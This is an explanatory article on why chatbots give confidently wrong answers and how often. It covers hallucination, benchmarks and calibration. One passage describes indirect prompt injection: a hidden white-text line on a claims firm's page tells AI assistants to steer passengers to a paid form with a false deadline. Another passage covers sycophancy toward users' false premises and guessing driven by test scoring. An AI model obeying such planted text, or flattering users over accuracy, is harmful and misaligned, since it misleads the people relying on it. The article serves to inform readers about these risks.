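# The risks of relying on chatbots that are confidently wrong and miss planted misinformation

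## How a chatbot produces an answer and where errors enter

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. People ask chatbots about medicines, taxes, contracts and travel, and may act on the replies. Some replies contain a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Others repeat misinformation that someone else wrote. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation as false or misleading information regardless of intent. Both kinds of reply can read exactly like a correct one because of how the program builds them.

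### Predicting the next piece of text

A language model's only job is to estimate which *token* comes next in a text. Tokens may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains the training with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The model receives "Mary" and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program compares this estimate with the actual next token, "had", and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its *weights*) so that "had" would get a higher probability next time. Then the model receives "Mary had", and the process repeats across books, Wikipedia, forums and many other sources.

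The adjustment depends on a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If the model gave "had" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalty doesn't measure whether the text is true, so training on a false sentence adjusts the weights to make that sentence more probable, just as training on a true one does.

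Language models learn facts because facts help them predict text. CSET gives the example of an unfinished sentence about the actress who played Rose in *Titanic*. The best continuation is "Kate Winslet", so a model that predicts it has also answered the question of who played Rose.

Training produces a model's numerical weights. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company's models keep no copies of the texts they learned from, though OpenAI also removes duplicate documents to make a model less likely to repeat them. The weights also don't record which page each fact came from.

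To write a reply, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The choice is partly random. OpenAI notes that "Instead of turning left, she turned" can end in "right", "around" or "back", and that the same question may therefore get different answers.

### From text predictor to assistant

This first stage produces a *base model*, which makes a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares how two versions of the same small model respond to a prompt in which someone overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The base version continues the text, because that is all it has been trained to do. The other version has gone through *post-training*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or graders prefer.

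The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods developers use to train a model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward outputs that people like and penalise those that people dislike. In a third method, they use a program to check answers, such as the result of a calculation, and reward the correct ones.

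Post-training shapes how a chatbot sounds as well as how useful it is. If raters prefer crisp answers to hedged ones and don't check them, training makes the chatbot more likely to give crisp answers, whether or not they are right. Many tests also give no points for *abstention* (saying "I don't know" or declining to answer), so a chatbot can score higher by guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

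### What the model reads before it answers

Besides the weights, an answer depends on the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and the results from any tools, such as a search engine. The answer is also added to the context as the model writes it, so the model reads any early mistake when it produces the next sentence. Several recent Claude models allow a context of up to a million tokens, although Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as it fills up.

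*Retrieval* means fetching web pages or documents and adding them to the context. According to Google, Gemini first determines whether a search could improve the answer, then writes one or more search queries, processes the results, and composes a reply with citations. ChatGPT works in much the same way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target a certain protein in cancer. ChatGPT turns the question into a short search query, looks at the results, and may then send a narrower query. The user writes neither query, and a badly chosen one can leave the right page out of the results.

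A chatbot may also draw on saved memory, meaning details it keeps from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. ChatGPT selects whatever seems relevant and may use it to word a web search. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. A mistaken detail from an old chat can shape a new answer in the same way. The user can open a list of the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

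### Why a fluent answer costs the same with or without the fact

Most language models are *transformers*, which pass text through a fixed number of processing layers. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025), a paper about biological data that also describes the standard design, notes that the number of sequential steps stays constant however long the input is. The model therefore puts every token through the same number of layers, whether the sentence is true or invented.

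The spread of probabilities may differ between a fact the model has learned and one it has not. To take invented figures, a model that has learned a certain sum might put 95% of its probability on "€400". A model that has not learned it might put 30% on "€400", 30% on "€250" and the rest on other amounts. In both cases the software picks one amount and prints it, and it looks the same on the screen. A person who is unsure of a fact tends to hesitate or look it up, but a chatbot does so only if it has been trained or set up to.

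Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that a hallucination looks like a bug but is "just the LLM [large language model] doing what it always does" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, can spend many more tokens on a hard question than on an easy one, and may use some of them to search or to reconsider. Post-training can also teach a model to hedge when its probabilities are spread out, so an expression of doubt may be a sign that the answer is less reliable. Polish alone is very weak evidence that an answer is correct, but readers tend to rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of *overreliance*, which means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, and attributes it to fluent and confident presentation.

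### One question, five ways of going wrong

Suppose a passenger asks a chatbot, "How much compensation am I owed for a cancelled flight?" Her airline cancelled her flight from Madrid to Berlin, about 1,900 km, five days before departure because of a mistake in the crew schedule, and offered no replacement.

The Council of the EU's *Air passenger rights* sets out the rules. They cover flights within the EU, flights leaving it, and flights into it on an EU airline. Compensation may be due if the airline cancels less than 14 days before departure. The amount is €250 for flights of up to 1,500 km, €400 for longer flights within the EU and other flights of up to 3,500 km, and €600 for the rest. Our passenger should get €400. Her question leaves out the route, the notice and the cause, so a good reply would ask for them or lay out the conditions. This example assumes that she has supplied them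 and the chatbot still gets the answer wrong.

The model may lack the fact. Nobody could work out the EU flight compensation amounts of €250, €400 and €600 from first principles, because legislators chose them, so a model has either picked them up in training or it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example of such patternless facts. A sentence that begins "Under EU rules you are entitled to" still needs an amount, and a model that lacks the real one supplies a plausible one, say €300. The passenger sees a short, assured paragraph with the wrong sum and quite possibly the right regulation number. A current model probably has these particular figures, since EU flight compensation is a well-covered subject. A guess is more likely on something obscure, such as the deadline for taking a claim to court in one member state. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way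 Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) would keep the word "hallucination" for an error like this, delivered without qualification. If the chatbot had written that it thought the sum was €300 but was not sure, the paper would call that a hypothesis.

The passenger may also make the mistake herself. Suppose a storm closed the airport, and she asks, "How do I claim the €400 the airline owes me?" Extraordinary circumstances exclude any compensation, as the law firm CMS notes in *New European Regulation on Air Passenger Rights*, and a storm of that kind is a standard case. Her question therefore contains a *false premise*, a false statement that a question takes for granted. The easiest way for the chatbot to continue is to help her with the claim, and post-training can add *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. She gets a well-organised claim letter,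 which may cite the correct regulation and distance band even though the airline doesn't owe her the money.

A chatbot that searches the web may find a page that is wrong. This is a particular danger in a *data void*, a subject on which little reliable material exists online, so that a few poor pages dominate the results. Errors can also occur on better-covered subjects, such as flight compensation. According to the claims company SkyRefund, in *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026), a reform that leaves the compensation amounts unchanged entered into force on 22 October 2026, but most of its new provisions apply only from 23 October 2027. A blogger who presents the whole reform as already applicable would mislead anyone flying in December 2026, and a chatbot could make the same mistake from an accurate page by missing the later date. In either case, the passenger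 sees the usual confident answer with a link to a real page, which makes it look as if someone had checked it.

Mike Caulfield, who writes about how people verify things online, complains that people now use "hallucination" for any error. Willison, quoting him, adds that an answer that correctly summarises false web content is not a hallucination. The distinction is worth keeping because made-up claims and claims repeated from false web pages need different fixes.

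A page can also contain text that its author wrote for the chatbot. Suppose the owner of a claims firm adds a line in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants to send every passenger to the firm's paid form and to mention a seven-day deadline. Human visitors can't see the line, but the model receives its words in the same context as the passenger's question and cannot reliably tell instructions from material to be read. In *indirect prompt injection*, a model follows instructions in a page, file or message that did not come from the user. Here, the passenger gets the correct sum of €400 followed by an urgent sentence about the form, and the correct sum makes the deadline seem right too.

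Finally, the falsehood may have been in the training text. If thousands of forum posts claimed that airlines owe double the ticket price, the model would learn this as readily as any true statement. Researchers call it *data poisoning* when somebody deliberately places false or harmful material in the training text, but honest mistakes and outdated rules can have the same effect. The passenger sees the same kind of paragraph as before, with no link and no mention of the forum. Asking again may not help her, because a guess of €300 might change to €250 on the second try, but a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly tends to come back unchanged.

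### Judging its own output and judging its input

Two different abilities would protect the passenger, and a model may have one without the other.

One is the ability to judge its own output, which she needs when the chatbot guesses. A model with this ability would separate the answers it has good grounds for from those it has made up. It could show the difference through its *stated confidence*, the certainty it expresses in words or as a percentage when asked. Stated confidence is useful to her only if it has good *calibration*, meaning that it matches accuracy. For example, answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The model could also go further with *self-correction*, which means finding and repairing an error in its own output without outside information.

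The other ability is judging the input, which is tested by false premises, bad pages and hidden instructions. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) distinguishes three sources that a model has to weigh: what it learned in training, the user's claims and the claims in a document. Researchers call a disagreement between these sources a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a factual question follows a statement that the capital of France is London.

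In that case the model should keep to what it learned. But no fixed rule works in every case, because a model whose training ended in 2025 should defer to an official page describing the 2026 reform. It also matters whether the user can see the conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) examines whether an answer shows the disagreement and whether the reader can tell which parts come from the document and which from the model. If the passenger reads that one page gives €300 but the model had learned €400, she at least knows what to look up.

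The two abilities are connected. Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs some awareness of its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give a page that contradicts it. False training text makes both harder. A model that has thoroughly learned the false rule about double the ticket price has little internal signal of doubt, and when a search brings up the Council's page with the correct €400, it may treat that page as wrong.

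## How often chatbot answers are wrong

A chatbot's error rate depends on what it is asked. A model may be right about almost every capital city but wrong about many minor court rulings. To estimate the chance of a wrong answer to a particular question, a user can start with the share of wrong answers that current models gave on a test of similar questions, then adjust for the differences.

Anyone who quotes an error rate should check what it counts. Some tests report wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. Others count unsupported claims within an answer, or answers that contain at least one error. For one leading model, three legitimate ways of counting the same results give 12%, 13% and 57%.

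### Expert facts from memory

Those three figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It measures how well models recall specialist facts and how often they make one up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system drew the questions from authoritative publications and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. Each question has one short, exact answer that only an expert should know. The model has no search engine or other tools and is instructed to answer only if it is confident.

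A second model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, that counts as no attempt. Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of all questions that fall into these four groups (correct, partial, incorrect, no attempt). Then:

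- accuracy = *c*
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)
- *hallucination rate* = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions that the model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not get right. The others are questions it answered only partially or not at all.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The gap between the two figures is the share of wrong answers, 79 − 67 = 12%. That leaves 9% for partial answers and abstentions. So out of 100 questions the model missed 21 and gave a wrong answer on 12 of them, a hallucination rate of 12/21, or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

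A definite answer from Fable 5.2 to a question like these has about a 13% chance of being wrong, or 12/(79 + 12). The 57% is higher because it counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 57% of those and no definite answer to the rest.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that limits their accuracy to about 65%. Out of 100 questions, either Gemini model therefore answers at least 14 fewer correctly than Fable 5.2, but it gives fewer than four wrong answers, while Fable 5.2 gives 12. Someone who can easily look up whatever the chatbot declines to answer is better off with Gemini on questions of this kind.

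LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining most of them, so a low rate doesn't make the answers it does give safe. The table illustrates this with two models from the test's launch in November 2025. It gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates. "Definite answers" are those graded correct or incorrect.

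| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or none | Hallucination rate | Wrong among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| GPT-5 (high) | first (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | first (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's because it gave far fewer definite answers. The definite answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's.

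The table also shows how fast the best models have improved. At launch, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and the highest net score was 4.8. A year later the best score is 67, on a harder set of questions. The gain probably doesn't come from models memorising the test questions. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

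### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain guessing in two stages. The first concerns the base model and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Birthdays that appear only once, for example in a single obituary, suggest that many others never appeared at all. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

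The second stage concerns scoring. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, it scores *p* points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so even a 1% chance makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests will produce a model that guesses.

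They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

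AA-Omniscience takes off one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. At 60%, answering earns 0.2 points on average. A model that answers whenever it is more likely right than wrong will make many errors, which is how Fable 5.2 can have the best net score while answering wrongly, instead of declining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. The ranking could change for a user who minds errors more. If each wrong answer took off 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and a Gemini model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that with an accuracy of only 50%.

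One objection to this account is that models guess even when told not to. Every model in AA-Omniscience was told to abstain when unsure, yet most still gave more wrong answers than right ones in 2025. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. They could reply that training had already ingrained the habit of guessing, and that the AA-Omniscience instruction doesn't specify how confident a model must be to answer. That is plausible, but it shifts the claim from how public tests score answers to what companies reward in training, and a survey of ten public tests is weak evidence about training.

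Another objection is that penalties for wrong answers can give a useless model a good score. Jackson and colleagues admit that a model that declined every question would score zero on AA-Omniscience, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models at launch. In practice, even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

The theory also explains little about falsehoods that models learn from their training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version, by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is whatever the source documents contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper assumes that the training text is free of errors and discusses false text only informally. Its mathematics therefore explains invented birthdays much better than it explains popular myths that appear many times in the training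 text.

Guessing is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers only from a fixed list, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Gemini 4's 4% shows that a far more useful system can also avoid guessing most of the time.

### Long answers with sources

Most people want an explanation from a chatbot and then ask follow-up questions about it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in this kind of conversation. It used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer programming. Another model then played the user and wrote two follow-up questions. Every question included a request for citations in the text of the answer.

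For law, research and medicine, a judging program checked up to five claims from each answer by searching the web and opening the full text of the cited sources. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or if the source didn't support what the model attributed to it. One failed claim described SimpleQA, a set of test questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but the SimpleQA questions have answers that do not change over time. For programming, the judge assessed each answer as a whole and failed it if it contained any invented software package or function.

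The table shows the percentage that failed, with and without web search, for the two models the researchers tested both ways, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 thinking.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
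| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where models without it had to cite references from memory. It made GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse in programming. The remaining errors came mainly from misreporting what sources said. On research questions, only 7% of Opus 4.5's claims had a bad reference once it could search, but 29.5% included details that the source didn't support.

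These percentages overstate how often the substance of an answer was false, because a true statement with the wrong source also fails. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Both models date from late 2025, and a similar test of the late-2026 models would probably give lower figures. GPT-5.2 thinking did better than its predecessor, GPT-5 thinking, which failed on 64.8%, and the more capable models in the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families did better than the smaller ones. The table is therefore better evidence of patterns in the errors than of how current models rank.

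Errors also carried over within a conversation. In the subjects that required citations, the failure rate rose in later answers, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared in a later one. In programming, the failure rate fell because the questions narrowed from "build this" to "fix this function". More reasoning helped unevenly. In law, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5 stayed around 45% at all three of its settings.

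Fan and colleagues also tested models on 350 short questions, some about things that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to make up an answer about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the training text contains a little information about the obscure items, enough to give a guess some chance of being right, which fits the scoring argument. A chatbot that abstains when asked about a made-up book may therefore still invent the plot of a little-known real one.

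### Easy questions, asked more than once

Chatbots can make errors on easy questions as well as expert ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly.

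The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a group, the average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). Each of the top five had some success in every group, so the models had the ability but did not apply it consistently. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

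The choice of questions pushes these error rates up. Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would produce fewer errors, but even small error rates matter to anyone who needs many correct answers in a row. If each answer has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of twenty correct answers in a row is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

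### News

News is harder for a chatbot because the facts change after training ends. One of the largest international studies is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions in May and June 2025 and graded 2,709 answers.

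In the study, 45% of the answers had a significant problem. This widely quoted figure includes problems with sourcing and missing context as well as accuracy, so it is not the share of false answers. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, and a missing or wrong link was enough to count. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and significant problems with missing context in 14%. Gemini raised the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for every other assistant.

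How often answers had a significant problem, not counting problems with sourcing, depended heavily on the question. The rate was 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 47% for a question about the still-changing death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

The study has limits. The graders worked for broadcasters with a stake in how chatbots treat their journalism. The questions asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few users do, and this may have caused some of the sourcing faults. The results are also old for this field. The share of answers about BBC material with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

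No later round seems to have replaced these figures. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July 2026. The closest thing to an update is a separate study by Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots. It asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

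Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that, across all subjects, 25% of Gemini's answers, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's contained at least one false claim. The accuracy score in Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* implies a figure of about 9% for ChatGPT. Many of the errors were small and precise, such as a share price off by a few dollars. Others were serious. For example, Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

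Chatbots rank differently on different kinds of tests. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' study and second best in Forum AI's. A Claude model now leads on specialist facts, but the Claude version in Forum AI's study made false claims in four out of ten answers, even though it used the best sources of the four chatbots. These totals don't separately count answers that repeat false claims someone planted online.

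### From test questions to everyday ones

Test questions lack much of what makes ordinary questions difficult. Each AA-Omniscience question includes every detail needed and has one correct answer, whereas a person asking about a benefit or a medicine often leaves out their country, age or circumstances. But test writers also discard questions that most models get right, and everyday users ask those all the time. Models also answer AA-Omniscience questions without search, and the leading score comes from the highest reasoning setting, which a user of a free chatbot may not get.

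Chatbots have had mixed results in studies that ask ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, but some changed from day to day. Typical errors were giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it.

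The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, asked chatbots more than 22,000 computer-written questions about public services and compared their answers with the government's website. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct, but quality varied a lot, particularly on specialised topics. The models included small and older ones, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and ChatGPT-4o.

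Error rates can be very low on well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 thinking with web search on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, about 3% of which contain errors. They also cite an error rate of around 1% of claims for the GPT-5 models, even without search, on LongFact, which asks for long answers on familiar topics. But a long answer has more chances to be wrong. If an answer makes twenty independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, it has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

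The following estimates are rough, and the figures for claims and for answers are not interchangeable.

| Kind of question | Starting estimate | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Short, well-documented fact, with search | Up to 5% of answers wrong | SimpleQA |
| Long explanation of a familiar topic | About 1% of claims wrong | LongFact |
| Simple counting or reading task | 2% to 4% of answers wrong, for the best models | Humanity's First Exam |
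| Specialist fact, without search | About 13% of definite answers wrong, for the most accurate model | AA-Omniscience |
| Specialist explanation with citations, with search | 30% to 38% of claims unsupported, for late-2025 models | HalluHard |
| Recent news | 9% to 43% of answers with a false claim, depending on the chatbot | Forum AI |

The estimated error rate should be higher for obscure subjects, for rules that changed recently or differ from place to place, and for small or free versions of a chatbot. It should be lower for common questions that include the necessary details, and for models newer than those tested.

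The passenger whose flight from Madrid to Berlin was cancelled might ask a chatbot three questions. The amount of compensation is a well-documented fact, so if the chatbot uses search, she could start by assuming a 5% chance of error. The deadline for going to court in one member state is a specialist fact, and 13% is a reasonable starting estimate if the chatbot answers from memory. Which parts of the 2026 reform already apply is closer to news, so she might use the broadcasters' 20% figure for significant accuracy problems. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three answers are right is 0.95 × 0.87 × 0.80, or about 66%. Although each answer is more likely right than wrong, she has roughly a one in three chance of acting on at least one wrong answer.

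## What a chatbot's stated confidence is worth

An error rate for one kind of question doesn't show the passenger which of her three answers is wrong, so she could ask the chatbot how sure it is of each. Suppose it says it is 90% sure of the deadline it gave her for going to court. That figure helps her only if the model tends to give higher figures when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers.

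### Measuring calibration

A single answer can't show whether a model is well calibrated, since even a good forecaster will sometimes be wrong at 90%. Researchers therefore look at many answers together. To compute the *expected calibration error* (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

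ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *n* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ the number in bin *k*, *c*ₖ their average confidence and *a*ₖ the share that were right.

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better on both measures. Take a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81)/100 = 0.25. If the model always stated 70%, the score would be (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49)/100 = 0.21.

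| Stated confidence, for a model right on 70 of 100 questions | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 |

A model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated here, but its stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to look up. The model in the last row is just as well calibrated, and its confidence figures also show which 40 answers most need checking. The two models have the same ECE, but the one in the last row has a better Brier score.

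The Brier score also gives a model no reason to bluff. If its real chance of being right is *q* and it states *p*, the expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Unlike tests that reward guessing, the Brier score rewards an honest figure.

### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that no model can train on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. Another quarter are exact calculations, and another quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last 50 are practically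 unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered the questions three times, giving a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the letter was correct. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess. The baseline is the score for guessing every time and stating 25%, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for first with 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline. The table adds a column, calculated from the published accuracies, showing the score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

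| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with one fixed figure | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

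The three leaders have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did well largely because it got more questions right. The volunteer got fewer right but was better at picking out the doubtful answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than a single fixed number. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a user would have done better to ignore the stated confidence and assume a 55% chance every time.

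Newer models usually had better (lower) scores. Claude Opus fell from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. But Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, was the worst of the 15. Larger models also beat smaller ones from the same generation.

The comparison with people is based on one volunteer, who answered everything in one session with internet access and a minute per question. Another volunteer could easily have scored 0.08 or 0.15. The gap of 0.002 between this person and the two best models is also smaller than the models' variation between runs.

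The format probably also makes the models' calibration look better than it is. A question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously hard, so a model can earn a good score by stating low confidence on all questions of that type. Everyday questions aren't so clearly divided into easy and hard, and the user's prompt seldom indicates how often a random guess would be right. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence but were right far more often than that, while the volunteer was right only 28% of the time. The wrong options may have hinted at the right answer, in which case these questions are a poor measure of doubt. The test also predates Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, whose calibration may well be better.

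### Why post-training harms calibration

A base model's probabilities tend to be well calibrated because its training penalty, the average of −log *p*, is lowest when those probabilities match how often each token follows. If a certain kind of sentence continues with "€400" 60% of the time, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "€400" a probability of 60%.

In post-training, by contrast, a developer might give the model one point for each right answer. Suppose "€400" has a 60% chance of being right and "€250" has a 40% chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always answers "€400" earns 0.6. Training for points therefore pushes the model's probability of answering "€400" towards 100%. The model gets more questions right, but its probabilities no longer show how doubtful the answer was.

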